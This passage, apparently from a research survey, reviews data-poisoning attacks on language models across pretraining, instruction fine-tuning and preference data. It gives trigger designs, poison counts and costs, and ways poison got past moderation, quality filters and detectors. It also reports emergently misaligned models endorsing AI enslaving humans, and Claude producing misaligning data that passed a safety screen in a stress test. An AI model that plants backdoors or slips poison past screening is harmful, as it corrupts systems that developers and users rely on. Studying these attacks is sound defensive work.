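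Three of the four goals survived, but only in the sense that the researchers could measure some difference from an unpoisoned model. The failure of the jailbreak isn't very reassuring. The trigger still had an effect, but the model often fell into incoherent repetition instead of giving a harmful answer. Zhang and colleagues suspect that their models were too weak to learn the behaviour, because the models were trained on only about 5% of the data used for the original Olmo. All four goals concern the text a chatbot produces, but Hu and colleagues later used pretraining poison to change the actions of agents.

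Zhang and colleagues also repeated the gibberish attack with less poison. It still clearly worked at 0.001%, or one million tokens, but not at 0.0001%.

### 250 documents

Every model in that study trained on the same amount of text, so a smaller share of poison always meant a smaller amount of it too. The results therefore can't show whether the share or the amount matters. Souly and colleagues separated the two by holding the number of poisoned documents fixed while changing the size of the dataset.

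The researchers trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters on about 20 tokens per parameter, a common rule of thumb for using computing power efficiently. They also trained the two smaller sizes on half as much text and on twice as much, making eight combinations of model and dataset size. They trained each combination with 100, 250 and 500 poisoned documents, using three random seeds for each amount, for a total of 72 models.

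The attack again aimed to make the model produce gibberish after a trigger. With 250 or 500 poisoned documents, the trigger raised perplexity by more than 200 at the end of training, over four times the threshold for success, in all eight combinations of model size and document count. With 100 documents, the attack failed at every size. The backdoor also tended to appear at about the same stage of training across model sizes, once the models had been trained on a similar number of poisoned documents.

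In the main runs, larger models also trained on more clean text. Larger models generally learn from fewer examples, so their faster learning could have cancelled out the dilution. The extra runs, on half and double the data, held model size fixed and gave similar results. They are better evidence that dilution matters little, although they varied the clean data by only a factor of four, compared with more than 20 across the whole experiment.

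The two studies' results agree well when measured in tokens. Souly and colleagues failed with 100 documents, or about 168,000 tokens, and succeeded with 250, or 420,000. Zhang and colleagues found a threshold between 100,000 and one million tokens. They used different documents and measured the result after fine-tuning, so the agreement may be partly luck, but it suggests that a few hundred thousand tokens are enough for this backdoor in models of up to 13 billion parameters.

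Gibberish is also unusually easy to teach, so Souly and colleagues tested the switch from English to German as well. To save money, they resumed training from the halfway point of Pythia, a public model with 6.9 billion parameters whose developers released versions from throughout its training. Poisoned examples made up between 0.1% and 5% of the new training data. Success again depended mainly on how many poisoned examples the model had seen.

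But the number needed can be much higher than 250. In a related test, Souly and colleagues trained Pythia on batches made up entirely of poisoned examples, and the backdoor worked well after four batches of 1,024, or about 4,100 examples. Part of the difference comes from how the poison was packed. They found that poison is less efficient when it is concentrated in a few batches, perhaps because the model needs a certain number of separate updates to learn the behaviour. Even so, 250 examples can't be assumed to be enough for every backdoor.

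The language-switching backdoor had little effect on general performance. A poisoned Pythia model scored within one percentage point of the original on seven standard benchmarks. At first, the model sometimes switched languages after phrases that only resembled the trigger. Further clean training quickly corrected this, which would help an attacker who poisoned the corpus early.

### What happens after the poison stops

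Clean training also weakens the backdoor. Souly and colleagues poisoned Pythia until the trigger worked almost every time, then continued pretraining on clean text for at least 1,700 more steps. The trigger's success rate fell slowly, at a rate that depended on how they had mixed in the poison. In one version it fell faster than in another at first, but was higher after 3,000 steps. Because they had compared only three mixtures, they declined to draw a general rule.

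Fine-tuning aimed at the behaviour worked much better. When Souly and colleagues trained the poisoned Pythia on 2,000 examples in which the user asks a question in German and the model answers in English, the attack's success rate fell almost to zero. They meant this as a stand-in for safety training, where a model learns to give harmless answers to harmful requests. The test favours the defender, though, because the examples target exactly the behaviour the attacker planted. A developer who doesn't know about the backdoor would have to include the right examples by chance.

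Souly and colleagues poisoned 72 models to produce gibberish but didn't go on to train them as assistants, so their evidence that 250 documents are enough covers models only at the end of pretraining. Zhang and colleagues showed that a gibberish attack can survive assistant training, but the smallest amount of poisoned data that worked for them was more than twice as large.

### False medical claims and favoured brands

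Gibberish is easy to measure, but few attackers would go to much trouble to make a chatbot produce it. They would more plausibly want it to spread a false claim or recommend a product.

In a 2025 *Nature Medicine* study, Alber and colleagues replaced one million of 100 billion training tokens (0.001%) with false claims about vaccines. According to a passage from the study quoted in Futurism's *Poison the AI Well*, this took 2,000 articles, generated for $5, and increased harmful content in the model's output by 4.8%. *Challenges of Implementing LLMs in Clinical Practice*, a review, reports that the poisoned models did as well as unpoisoned ones on standard language benchmarks. NYU Langone, the hospital system where the team works, reports that popular medical benchmarks also failed to detect the poisoning.

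The 4.8% increase is modest, and its importance depends on how often the clean model already gave harmful answers. The $5 covers only writing the articles, not getting them into a corpus, although fluent articles should be more likely to get in than strings of random characters.

The proposed defence checks the model's answers instead of its training data. It compares the claims in an answer with a biomedical knowledge graph, a database that stores medical facts as links between things such as drugs and diseases. The check caught 91.9% of harmful outputs, and 81.3% of the outputs it flagged were harmful. It can run almost in real time and doesn't depend on how an error arose, so it may also catch errors that poisoning didn't cause. But the model stays poisoned, and the method needs a database of accepted facts, which doesn't exist for matters of opinion such as whether Citroen makes better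 cars than Renault.

Graf and colleagues used that question, along with comparisons of Boeing with Airbus and Pfizer with Moderna. They trained models of 65 million to 1.3 billion parameters on web text that contained short exchanges favouring one side. They compared the probabilities each model assigned to answers favouring either side, using 20 comparisons per pair that weren't in the training data. A score of 50% means no preference.

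These are the results for the 1.3-billion-parameter model, averaged over the three pairs:

| Poison share | After pretraining | After instruction fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| None | 52.5% | 51.3% |
| 0.001% | 63.7% | 53.6% |
| 0.01% | 71.2% | 54.6% |
| 0.1% | 71.5% | 54.0% |

Pretraining on the poisoned corpus clearly shifted the preference, but raising the poison share above 0.01% hardly increased the shift. Clean instruction fine-tuning then removed most of the effect. The remaining two or three points could easily be noise, given how few test questions there were. Graf and colleagues also tested poison without the labels that made it look like a dialogue, so that it would blend in better with real comments. At this model size, none of that version's effect remained after fine-tuning. The smallest model kept more of the bias. At a poison share of 0.1%, its shift was 18.6 points before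 fine-tuning and 7.4 points after.

This result is less alarming than that of Zhang and colleagues, who found a lasting bias in models of up to 7 billion parameters. Both studies measured likelihoods, so neither shows how often a user would read a slanted recommendation.

The access estimates make the attack look harder still. The 1.3-billion-parameter model trained on about 52 billion tokens, so a share of 0.001% was 520,000 tokens of praise for one brand. Assuming about 50 tokens per comment, that's over 10,000 comments in the final corpus. If 4% of posted comments get through, the attacker would have to post about 260,000. In Graf and colleagues' measurements, fine-tuning then removed most of the resulting bias.

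### A backdoor whose trigger isn't in the data

In all these attacks, the poison contains the behaviour that the attacker wants, and a defender who knew the trigger could search the corpus for it. *Winter Soldier* (Bouaziz, Usunier and colleagues, 2025), however, showed that an attacker can make models learn a secret response to a secret prompt even when neither sequence appears in the training data.

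The method relies on how training works. Each text that a model trains on pushes its weights in some direction, called a gradient. Bouaziz and colleagues calculated the push that the secret itself would give, then used a computer search to find other texts that push in nearly the same direction. Writing g(secret) and g(poison) for the two gradients, the search looks for a poison text that maximises

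cos(g(secret), g(poison))

where cos is the cosine of the angle between them. It equals 1 if they point in exactly the same direction and 0 if they are unrelated. A model that trains on enough of these texts moves towards the secret without ever reading it.

Bouaziz and colleagues proposed a benign use for such texts. A dataset's owner could plant them before publishing it, then query other people's models to find out which had trained on it. They tested models with 135 million, 360 million and 1.4 billion parameters, and poison made up less than 0.005% of the tokens. The secret response consisted of random tokens from a vocabulary of about 49,000. An unpoisoned model would rank a given one of these tokens among its 20 most likely next tokens only about 0.04% of the time, so a few matches are very strong evidence that a model trained on the dataset. For the largest model, the probability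 of getting as many matches by chance was about 10⁻⁵⁵.

That number measures how sure the owner can be that the model trained on the dataset. It isn't a success rate, because a token can be among the top 20 and still never appear in the output. The attacker also has to train a similar model first and know which tokeniser, the program that splits text into tokens, the victim uses. The poison reads as a jumble of unrelated words, and a standard quality classifier labelled all the texts low quality, so an ordinary filter would have removed them. Bouaziz and colleagues didn't test whether the secret survives later fine-tuning. For now, their result is mainly a reason not to rely on searches for suspicious triggers or answers.

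### Attempts outside the laboratory

Carlini and colleagues checked whether anyone had already used the lapsed-domain attack by searching two image datasets for sites that had changed owners and whose pictures had also changed. Only one site matched, and its new owner was a domain speculator who served advertisements. The search covered one method in image data up to 2022, so it can't rule out poisoned text.

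Some attempts to seed the web with text are better documented. The Pravda network is a large group of websites that republish pro-Kremlin material in dozens of languages. The sites attract few human readers, so some researchers suspect they are meant for AI systems. NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites, reported in March 2025 that ten leading chatbots repeated the network's false claims in about a third of its tests. A study published that year in the *Harvard Kennedy School Misinformation Review* found a much lower rate, about 5%, and attributed the repetition more to a shortage of reliable pages on obscure topics than to deliberate manipulation.

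Neither result measures data poisoning, because the chatbots may have found the pages through web search. Isolating the effect of training would require comparing the model, with search turned off, to an otherwise identical model trained without the network's pages. In practice, only the developer could do that.

In January 2026, activists launched Poison Fountain, a campaign that encourages website owners to feed AI crawlers text containing subtle errors. Participating sites are easy to count, but it is much harder to find out what developers filter out, and nobody has published a measurement of the campaign's effect on a trained model.

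### The attacks compared

| Study and date | What the attacker controls | Amount of poison (count and share) | Task | Model and size | Result | Defences tested |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carlini and colleagues, 2023 | Pictures on lapsed domains, but not their captions | 1,000 images; 0.00025% | Mislabel a chosen image | Image recognition model trained on LAION-400M | 60% success | None in the training test; hashes would block the swap |
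| Zhang and colleagues, October 2024 | Documents in the corpus | 1 million to 100 million tokens; 0.001% to 0.1% | Gibberish after a trigger | Olmo-type models, 604 million to 7 billion | Up to 100% of prompts at 0.1%; still clear at 0.001% | Survived instruction fine-tuning and preference training |
| Zhang and colleagues, October 2024 | Documents in the corpus | 100 million tokens; 0.1% | Prompt theft, jailbreaking, slanted beliefs | Same models | Measurable prompt theft and bias; no consistent rise in unsafe answers | Same training; jailbreaking did not survive |
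| Souly and colleagues, October 2025 | Documents in the corpus | 100, 250 or 500 documents; 250 are 0.00016% of tokens at 13 billion parameters | Gibberish after a trigger | 72 models, 600 million to 13 billion | Perplexity up by more than 200 with 250 or 500; failure with 100 | None on these models |
| Souly and colleagues, October 2025 | Part of the data in resumed pretraining | About 4,100 examples in all-poison batches; 0.1% to 5% in mixed runs | Switch from English to German | Pythia, 6.9 billion | Close to 100% before further clean training | Slow decay under clean pretraining; near zero after targeted fine-tuning |
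| Alber and colleagues, 2025 | Documents in the corpus | 2,000 articles; 0.001% of tokens | Vaccine misinformation, no trigger | Language model trained on 100 billion tokens | Harmful content up 4.8% | Knowledge-graph check caught 91.9% of harmful outputs |
| Bouaziz and colleagues, June 2025 | Documents in the corpus, plus knowledge of the tokeniser and model design | Repeated short texts; under 0.005% of tokens | Secret response to a secret prompt, both absent from the corpus | 135 million to 1.4 billion | Chance explanation ruled out (p about 10⁻⁵⁵ for the largest) | Quality classifier flagged all the poison |
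| Graf and colleagues, July 2026 | Comments on other people's pages | 250 surviving comments need about 190,000 random pages | Reach the corpus | No model trained in this test | About 0.13% of attempts succeed | Dolma 3 filters, included in the estimate |
| Graf and colleagues, July 2026 | Documents in the corpus | About 520,000 to 52 million tokens for the largest model; 0.001% to 0.1% | Brand preference, no trigger | 65 million to 1.3 billion | Preference up 11 to 19 points in the largest model | Instruction fine-tuning cut this to 2 to 3 points |

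## Poisoning instruction fine-tuning data

Attacks on fine-tuning data need much less poisoned data than attacks on a pretraining corpus. Souly and colleagues used 250 documents, or 420,000 tokens, to plant a gibberish backdoor in pretraining. Most published attacks on instruction data use between two and a few hundred short requests with answers. These attacks need less data probably partly because the examples show the misbehaviour in the same question-and-answer format users see. Developers also tend to train on a fine-tuning dataset several times, and there is less later training that could weaken the backdoor.

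Getting the examples in is harder, because developers don't collect instruction data with a crawler. An attacker could get a job with a contractor that writes the answers. Souly and colleagues mention this route but note that few studies have examined its feasibility. Contributing to a shared dataset may be easier. The fine-tuning survey by Li and colleagues describes organisations that depend on crowd workers and open-source communities for instruction data and have trouble vetting it.

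Companies such as OpenAI also sell fine-tuning as a service. A customer uploads examples and gets a customised copy of the model. A dishonest customer controls the whole dataset but corrupts only their own copy. An honest customer can become a victim by uploading a dataset that someone else has poisoned.

As with pretraining, most published success rates assume that the attacker has already got in.

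### The first attacks, 2023 and 2024

In *Poisoning Language Models During Instruction Tuning*, Wan, Wallace and colleagues (2023) taught models to treat any text that mentions James Bond as positive. They fine-tuned models on ten datasets for judging sentiment or detecting abuse, with about 500 examples each, and spread 100 poisoned examples, about 2% of the data, over five of them. These were negative texts about James Bond with positive labels.

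They then tested the models on thirteen tasks that weren't in the training data, including the detection of hate speech and personal attacks. A model with 3 billion parameters labelled 92.8% of negative texts that mentioned James Bond as positive, and its accuracy on ordinary texts didn't suffer. An attacker therefore doesn't have to know which tasks users will give the model. The attacker needs a similar model to pick good examples, but doesn't need access to the victim's model.

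Wan and colleagues also tried to make a model fail at any task whenever the trigger appeared. The attack worked much better when they spread the poisoned examples over more training tasks. When they put 756 poisoned examples into only two tasks, the trigger lowered scores on new tasks by 10.6 points. It lowered even an unpoisoned model's scores by 8.1 points, because inserting a name into a text can change the correct answer. When they spread the same number of examples over 36 tasks, scores fell by 43 to 46 points. An attacker who can poison only a few tasks in a large dataset may therefore do much less damage than the number of poisoned examples suggests.

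Other researchers soon moved from poisoning labels to poisoning free-text answers. Shu and colleagues (2023), in *On the Exploitability of Instruction Tuning*, had a language model write answers that included a brand name, and paired them with ordinary requests. They also built a version that trains models to refuse harmless requests. Neither attack needs a trigger. The answers read fluently, so Li and colleagues expect human reviewers to struggle to spot them.

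Yan, Yadav and colleagues (2024), in *Backdooring Instruction-Tuned Large Language Models with Virtual Prompt Injection*, used a whole topic as the trigger. They added 52 poisoned examples, 0.1% of the dataset, and the share of negative answers to questions about Joe Biden rose from 0% in the unpoisoned model to 40%. According to the survey by Li and colleagues, filtering the data for quality removed most of this poison, while telling the finished model to be unbiased had almost no effect.

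### What correct labels cost the attacker

Wan and colleagues repeated the James Bond attack with clean-label poison, meaning examples with correct labels. The success rate was 55.6% with 100 examples, 71.6% with 200 and 77.6% with 400, compared with 92.8% for 100 wrongly labelled examples.

In one study that Fendley and colleagues reviewed, an attack that used correct labels had to poison about ten times as much of the data, 1.5% instead of 0.145%. There is no reason to expect the same factor elsewhere. Li and colleagues summarise an attack by Xu and colleagues that changed only the task instructions, not the texts or labels. It worked better than earlier attacks that altered the texts, and the effect carried over to more than ten tasks outside the training data.

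The distinction is also less clear for open-ended requests. A checker can see that a scathing film review isn't positive, but a critical answer about a politician may be accurate in every sentence. Someone would have to read many answers on the same topic to notice that they all lean the same way.

### How many examples it takes

Souly and colleagues repeated their test during fine-tuning to see whether an attack's success depends on the number of poisoned examples or their share of the data. They fine-tuned the 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1, an open model, to comply with harmful requests when a trigger was present and refuse them otherwise. They varied the amount of clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples, and success still depended mainly on the number of poisoned examples. One model trained on 1,000 examples, 100 of them poisoned, complied with 96% of harmful requests that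 contained the trigger.

They got a similar result with GPT-3.5 Turbo, through OpenAI's fine-tuning service, for a backdoor that switches the answer from English to German. Success passed 80% at between 50 and 90 poisoned examples whether the dataset had 1,000, 10,000 or 100,000 examples. As a share of the data, that ranges from 9% down to 0.05%. They fitted a curve to these results:

ASR = (2/n)^(0.9^β)

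n is the number of examples in the dataset and β is the number of poisoned ones. Solving for a success rate of 80% gives about 32 poisoned examples when n is 1,000 and about 37 when n is 100,000. On this curve, an attacker needs about five more examples to poison a dataset a hundred times larger. The curve's estimates are clearly too low, since the measured thresholds were between 50 and 90, and Souly and colleagues caution that other formulas could behave similarly over the same range. The curve is mainly useful for showing how little dataset size matters.

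However, the number of poisoned examples required depended heavily on the learning rate, which sets how far each training step moves the weights. With 1,000 examples in the dataset, the German backdoor needed 20 poisoned examples at the highest learning rate tested and 90 at the lowest. GPT-3.5 Turbo also needed more poisoned examples than Llama for the same harmful-request backdoor, perhaps because of its size or the way OpenAI's service fine-tunes it.

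The order of the data also mattered, and the attack worked best when the poisoned examples were spread evenly. When they all came first, enough clean examples afterwards reduced the success rate to nearly zero. When they all came last, 100 were enough for the attack to succeed but 20 were not, and Souly and colleagues have no good explanation for why 20 could work at the start but not at the end. An outsider usually can't choose the order, but developers normally shuffle their data, which helps the attacker by spreading the poisoned examples roughly evenly.

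### Larger models and fine-tuning services

Bowen, Murphy and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Trends for Data Poisoning in LLMs*, tested whether larger models are easier to poison. They fine-tuned 24 open models with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters on datasets of 5,000 examples, of which 25 to 100 were poisoned. The poisoned examples were of three kinds: answers to harmful requests, text hostile to Joe Biden, and examples meant to plant a backdoor in code. They used a judge model to score each model's answers from 0 to 1 before and after fine-tuning, then related the rise in score to the logarithm of model size.

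Larger models learned significantly more from the harmful answers and the political bias, with slopes of 0.063 and 0.040 against the logarithm of model size. If the logarithms are natural, a model ten times as large would gain about 0.14 more on the first test and 0.09 more on the second. The slope for the code backdoor was smaller, at 0.024, and could have been due to chance.

In one family, Google's Gemma 2, larger models were harder to poison. Bowen and colleagues suggest that the small versions may be unusually easy to poison, rather than the large ones unusually resistant. Without Gemma 2, the trend for larger models to be easier to poison was significant for all three kinds of poison at the end of training.

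Earlier results on size are mixed. Wan and colleagues found that their James Bond attack worked more than twice as well on a model with 3 billion parameters as on one with 770 million. But their attack on all tasks did less damage to the largest model, lowering its scores by 25.0 points compared with 36.9 for the smallest. Where larger models are easier to poison, it may be because they need fewer examples to learn anything, or because their safety training is easier to undo. The experiments on open models can't separate these two explanations.

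Bowen and colleagues also used OpenAI's fine-tuning service to train four GPT models on their poisoned data. OpenAI's checks blocked GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini after fine-tuning on the harmful answers, but GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4, which had no check on the finished model, became moderately harmful. When the data was politically biased, the checks blocked only GPT-4o mini, and GPT-4 and GPT-4o reached nearly the highest possible bias score.

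The researchers then found a modified version of the harmful data that passed moderation when it made up 2% of an otherwise harmless dataset. GPT-4o refused 94% of harmful test prompts in the modified form before fine-tuning and 4% afterwards. The attacker in this case is a customer who controls everything in the upload. The attack dates from 2024, so it is weak evidence of how well OpenAI's current checks work.

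The political experiment is more relevant to attacks by outsiders, although Bowen and colleagues designed it to represent a company accidentally collecting one-sided news articles. Anyone who could plant such articles in the company's dataset could produce the same bias on purpose.

### Choosing which examples to poison

In most experiments, researchers pick the examples to poison at random. Muhamed, Diab and colleagues (2026), in *Pick Your Poison*, found that this can lead them to badly underestimate the danger. They kept the model, the clean data, the trigger and the number of poisoned examples fixed, and the attack's success rate still ranged from 3% to 80% depending on which examples they poisoned.

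Scoring each candidate separately and taking the best ones works poorly because the examples interact. In one test, the four examples that were strongest on their own had a 49% success rate as a set. A set of four built one example at a time, adding whichever helped most at each step, reached 76%. Four copies of the single best example had no effect.

There are about 10²¹ ways to choose nine examples from 900, which is too many to test. Muhamed and colleagues instead fine-tuned models on a sample of these nine-example sets and trained a small model to predict, from a set's text, how well that set would work. They used the predictions to decide which sets to test next.

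On three small benchmarks with an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, random sets succeeded 24% of the time on average. The study's selection method reached 77% after 1,500 fine-tuning runs, but an attacker who used the same number of runs to test random sets and kept the best would have reached 56%. So 32 of the 53 points gained came from being able to test the attack many times, and 21 came from the selection method.

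The search took about 76 GPU-hours for one small benchmark, and Muhamed and colleagues put the cloud cost of this sort of search at roughly $75 to $150. The cost is therefore a small obstacle. The need for inside knowledge is a bigger one, because the attacker tests the attack beforehand on the victim's model with the victim's clean data. The researchers also tried their chosen sets on nine other models. For two of the tasks, the sets beat the best of ten random sets on six of the models, but for the third they did so on only four. An outsider who doesn't know which model will be trained on the data would gain much less.

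The poison counts in the small benchmarks are very low, between two and five examples, but training repeated the data 50 times, so two examples meant 100 exposures. In Souly and colleagues' experiments with the German backdoor, training used each example once, so 50 to 90 examples meant 50 to 90 exposures. The two studies are fairly close in number of exposures.

Muhamed and colleagues also chose the smallest numbers of poisoned examples at which the attack worked, where careful selection can help most. Doubling the clean data while keeping the poison fixed cut these attacks' success to zero when every training step used the whole dataset. With the small random batches that developers normally use, individual runs still reached up to 71% success. This doesn't necessarily contradict the finding that dilution hardly matters, since even a slight weakening can make an attack that barely works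 fail.

The method also worked on Kimi K2.5, a trillion-parameter model, through a commercial fine-tuning service. Two chosen examples among 200 clean ones gave a 72% success rate, compared with 16% for an average random pair. The researchers didn't test any defences designed to find or remove the poison, but their results suggest that defences tested only on random poison have faced weaker attacks than an attacker could mount by choosing the examples.

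### Triggers that sound natural

Choosing examples well makes an attack stronger but not harder to spot. In *AutoBackdoor*, Li, Li and colleagues (2025) worked on hiding the attack. They had an AI agent invent a trigger that fits the topic, write the poisoned examples, revise those that looked awkward and fine-tune the model. In their main test, the phrase "fast food" made the model recommend McDonald's. Preparing 100 examples and training on them took about 21 minutes and cost well under a dollar.

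The researchers mixed 10 to 200 poisoned examples with 1,000 clean ones and tested three open models. With 200 poisoned examples, the models recommended McDonald's in 94% to 96% of triggered cases. With 10, they did so in 31% to 61%, though the poison may not have caused all of these recommendations, because an unpoisoned model asked about fast food will sometimes recommend McDonald's too.

Older attacks that insert an odd word worked about as well as the natural trigger, and sometimes better, but the natural trigger was harder to detect. When asked to pick out poisoned prompts, GPT-4 caught nearly all of those with crude triggers, 40% to 70% of those with subtler handmade triggers, and as few as 5% to 8% of the agent's. The test somewhat favours the attacker because the agent had already discarded examples that a language model found unnatural. A defender might do better by counting how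 often the dataset recommends McDonald's than by judging prompts one at a time.

Li and colleagues also describe their backdoors as harder to remove, but their figures only partly support this. When they applied four defences to the Llama model, the agent's backdoors still succeeded 69% to 93% of the time across the fast-food test and a second test involving a false claim about McDonald's. The handmade backdoors succeeded 64% to 96% of the time. Only one of the four defences was consistently less effective against the agent's poison than against the handmade poison.

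The attacks were less successful on harder tasks. The false claim attack had a success rate of 98% on Llama and 100% on Mistral, but 63% on Qwen. Attempts to make a model write glowing reviews of scientific papers succeeded 56% of the time even with half the fine-tuning data poisoned, and only if the model had already learned to write reviews. The researchers suspect that a short trigger has little influence in a text as long as a paper.

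### Data with nothing visibly wrong in it

A reviewer who knew what to look for could find the poison in all of these attacks. But some fine-tuning data changes a model in ways its content doesn't suggest.

According to the fine-tuning survey by Li and colleagues, Xie and colleagues removed the safety behaviour of ten models by fine-tuning them on only ten harmless questions with harmless answers. This worked about as well as openly harmful data would have. The attack trains the model in two stages, so the attacker has to control the order of training. A customer of a fine-tuning service can do this, but someone who contributes to a shared dataset cannot.

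Betley and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Misalignment*, found that faulty fine-tuning data in one domain can change a model's behaviour in others. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 programming requests answered with insecure code. The model then gave misaligned answers, such as that AI should enslave humans, to about 20% of a selected set of questions unrelated to programming. The effect disappeared when they kept the same code but changed the requests to say that it was for a security class. They also trained a version that was misaligned only when a trigger was present.

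This was a laboratory demonstration in which the researchers controlled all the data and used only insecure code, so we can infer little from the 20% figure about what an outsider could do with a few examples. A security tool could also find much of the insecure code, but a reviewer would probably miss that a flaw in programming answers could affect the model's views on humanity.

In *Subliminal Learning*, Cloud and colleagues (2025) used data with no fault in it. They instructed a model to love owls and had it write sequences of numbers. They filtered out everything except numbers, then fine-tuned a second copy of the original model on the sequences. This copy named the owl as its favourite animal more than 60% of the time, up from 12%. Fine-tuning on numbers written by a misaligned model also passed on some misalignment.

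The effect depended on both models having the same or very similar starting weights. If they do, training the second model to imitate any output of the first moves its weights towards the first model's, including the weights responsible for the preference for owls. The *Winter Soldier* attack on pretraining similarly relies on the fact that a text can push the weights in a chosen direction without containing the behaviour. Cloud and colleagues also controlled the whole dataset, so theirs is a laboratory demonstration too. The effect is a danger for developers because they often train models on text written by other models from the same family.

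Draganov and colleagues (2026) turned this into a poisoning attack in *Phantom Transfer*. They hid a trait in otherwise ordinary instruction data, and several models trained on it, including GPT-4.1, acquired the trait. Filtering the data didn't stop the attack, even when the defender knew how the poison had been made. Having another model paraphrase every example didn't stop it either. The researchers again prepared the data and trained the models themselves, but this attack comes closest to something an outsider could do, since people routinely download instruction datasets published by strangers.

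In October 2026, Balcells Obeso and colleagues at Anthropic reported in *Automated Subtle Emergent Misalignment Research* that data can pass a safety screen and still misalign a model. They instructed Claude to write such data for a small research model, and after repeated attempts it got misaligning data past the screen, mostly with fiction and role-play. In this stress test, the researchers controlled the data and allowed unlimited attempts. A contractor or dataset contributor would rarely get to test their work against a company's private filter, and many failed submissions might attract attention.

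Adding clean data can also strengthen an attack. Clarke and colleagues (*Diluting Poisoned Fine-Tuning Data Can Strengthen Its Effect*, November 2026) found that poison that did little on its own created a hidden backdoor in small models when mixed with clean examples that contrasted with it. The contrast may help the model learn which feature of the input separates the two kinds of answer. Souly and colleagues built a similar contrast into their harmful-request backdoor by including, for every poisoned example, one refusal of a harmful request without the trigger.

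This, too, is a laboratory demonstration in which the researchers chose both the poison and the clean data. An outsider normally controls only the poison, but might be able to guess what data a developer will mix it with. A developer who tests a suspicious dataset alone and finds it harmless can't assume it will stay harmless when mixed with other data.

### The attacks compared

| Study and date | What the attacker controls | Amount of poison (count and share) | Task | Model and size | Result | Defences tested |
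|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wan and colleagues, May 2023 | Examples in several shared datasets | 100; about 2% | Treat texts that mention James Bond as positive | Tk-Instruct, 3 billion | 92.8% with wrong labels; 55.6% with correct labels | Removing suspicious examples left 35.2%; stopping training early left 21.4% (both with wrong labels) |
| Yan and colleagues, 2024 | Examples in the dataset | 52; 0.1% | Negative answers about Joe Biden | Llama, 7 billion | Negative answers rose from 0% to 40% | Quality filter removed most poison; instructions to be unbiased barely helped |
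| Bowen and colleagues, August 2024 | Part of the dataset | 25 to 100; 0.5% to 2% | Comply with harmful requests; political bias; insecure code after a trigger | 24 open models, 1.5 to 72 billion | Larger models learned significantly more in two of three tests | None on the open models |
| Bowen and colleagues, August 2024 | Everything uploaded to a fine-tuning service | 100; 2% | Comply with harmful requests | GPT-4o, size undisclosed | Refusals fell from 94% to 4% | Passed OpenAI's moderation |
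| Souly and colleagues, October 2025 | Part of the dataset | 50 to 90; 0.05% to 9% | Switch from English to German | GPT-3.5 Turbo, size undisclosed | Over 80% | 100 examples targeting the behaviour cut success below 30% |
| Souly and colleagues, October 2025 | Part of the dataset | 100; 10% | Comply with harmful requests after a trigger | Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 96% | Near zero after long clean fine-tuning, in runs with all the poison first |
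| Li and colleagues (*AutoBackdoor*), November 2025 | Part of the dataset | 10 to 200; 1% to 17% | Recommend McDonald's when "fast food" appears | Three open models, 7 to 8 billion | 31% to 61% with 10 examples; 94% to 96% with 200 | Four removal methods left 71% to 90% on Llama |
| Muhamed and colleagues, September 2026 | Which examples to poison, with rehearsals on the victim's model and data | 2 to 5; 2% to 5% | Refuse requests, output a command, or comply with harmful requests after a trigger | Llama 3, 8 billion | 77% on average, against 24% for random sets | None |
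| Betley and colleagues, 2025 | The whole dataset (laboratory demonstration) | 6,000; 100% | Broad misalignment from insecure code | GPT-4o, size undisclosed | About 20% of selected questions | None |
| Cloud and colleagues, 2025 | The whole dataset (laboratory demonstration) | 10,000; 100% | Preference for owls, passed on through numbers | GPT-4.1 nano, size undisclosed | Rose from 12% to over 60% | Filter that allowed only numbers did not stop it |

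## Poisoning preference data and rewards

A dishonest rater can corrupt a preference pair without writing any text, but has less control over what the model learns than someone who writes fine-tuning answers. Most published attacks on preference data use thousands of poisoned pairs, far more than the number of poisoned examples that most attacks on instruction data use.

### From a swapped pair to the finished model

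Suppose a user asks how to pick a neighbour's lock. Answer A is a refusal and answer B gives instructions. An honest rater marks A as better, and a dishonest one marks B.

If the developer trains a separate reward model, the pair first affects the scores r(A) and r(B) that this model gives the two answers. With an honest label, training minimises

−log σ(r(A) − r(B))

where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)) turns any number into one between 0 and 1. This loss falls as A's score rises above B's. Swapping the labels makes A and B trade places in the formula, so training raises B's score instead.

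Reinforcement learning then trains the language model to maximise the reward for its own answers, minus a penalty for drifting from the original model. The swapped label affects the finished model only if the reward model generalises from it, the language model sometimes writes answers like B, and the extra reward for those answers outweighs the penalty.

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains the language model on the pair itself. Its loss is

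−log σ(m), where m = β log[π(A)/π₀(A)] − β log[π(B)/π₀(B)]

π(A) is the probability that the model currently gives answer A, and π₀(A) is the probability it gave A before this training. The margin m shows how far the model has moved towards preferring A, and β controls how closely it stays to its starting point. Each training step moves the weights in these directions:

- honest label: β σ(−m) × [∇log π(A) − ∇log π(B)]
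- swapped label: −β σ(m) × [∇log π(A) − ∇log π(B)]

The term in brackets is the direction of change that makes A more probable and B less probable. At the start m is 0 and σ(0) is 0.5, so the swapped pair changes the model as much as the correctly labelled pair would, but in the opposite direction. Once the model has learned from other data to refuse such requests, m might be 2. The correctly labelled pair would then have a weight of σ(−2) = 0.12 and the swapped pair a weight of σ(2) = 0.88, so the swapped pair would have about seven times as much effect.

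Because σ(m) and σ(−m) add up to 1, flipping a label always changes the step by β times the bracket. *Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF* (2026) uses this fact to build an attack. In the simplified "log-linear" models it studies, the bracket is also constant, so a flip has the same effect on the gradient throughout training. In a real language model, the bracket changes as the weights change.

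### A secret word that unlocks harmful answers

In *Universal Jailbreak Backdoors from Poisoned Human Feedback*, Rando and Tramèr (2023) imagined a rater who writes harmful requests, adds a secret word to each, and marks the more harmful answer as better. The rater wants the model to comply with any harmful request containing the word. They simulated this by altering part of a public Anthropic dataset of about 42,500 pairs, then trained a reward model and used it to train Llama 2 models with 7 and 13 billion parameters.

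The reward model was easy to corrupt. This table gives the results for the 7-billion-parameter models, where accuracy is how often the reward model scores the harmless answer higher when the trigger is present:

| Poisoned pairs | Reward model accuracy with trigger | Backdoor in the final model |
|---|---|---|
| None | 73.3% | No |
| 212 (0.5%) | 42.5% | No |
| About 1,300 (3%) | 38.2% | Only with a second pass of reinforcement learning |
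| About 1,700 (4%) | 30.4% | No |
| About 2,100 (5%) | 28.2% | Yes |
| About 4,250 (10%) | 27.2% | Yes, stronger |

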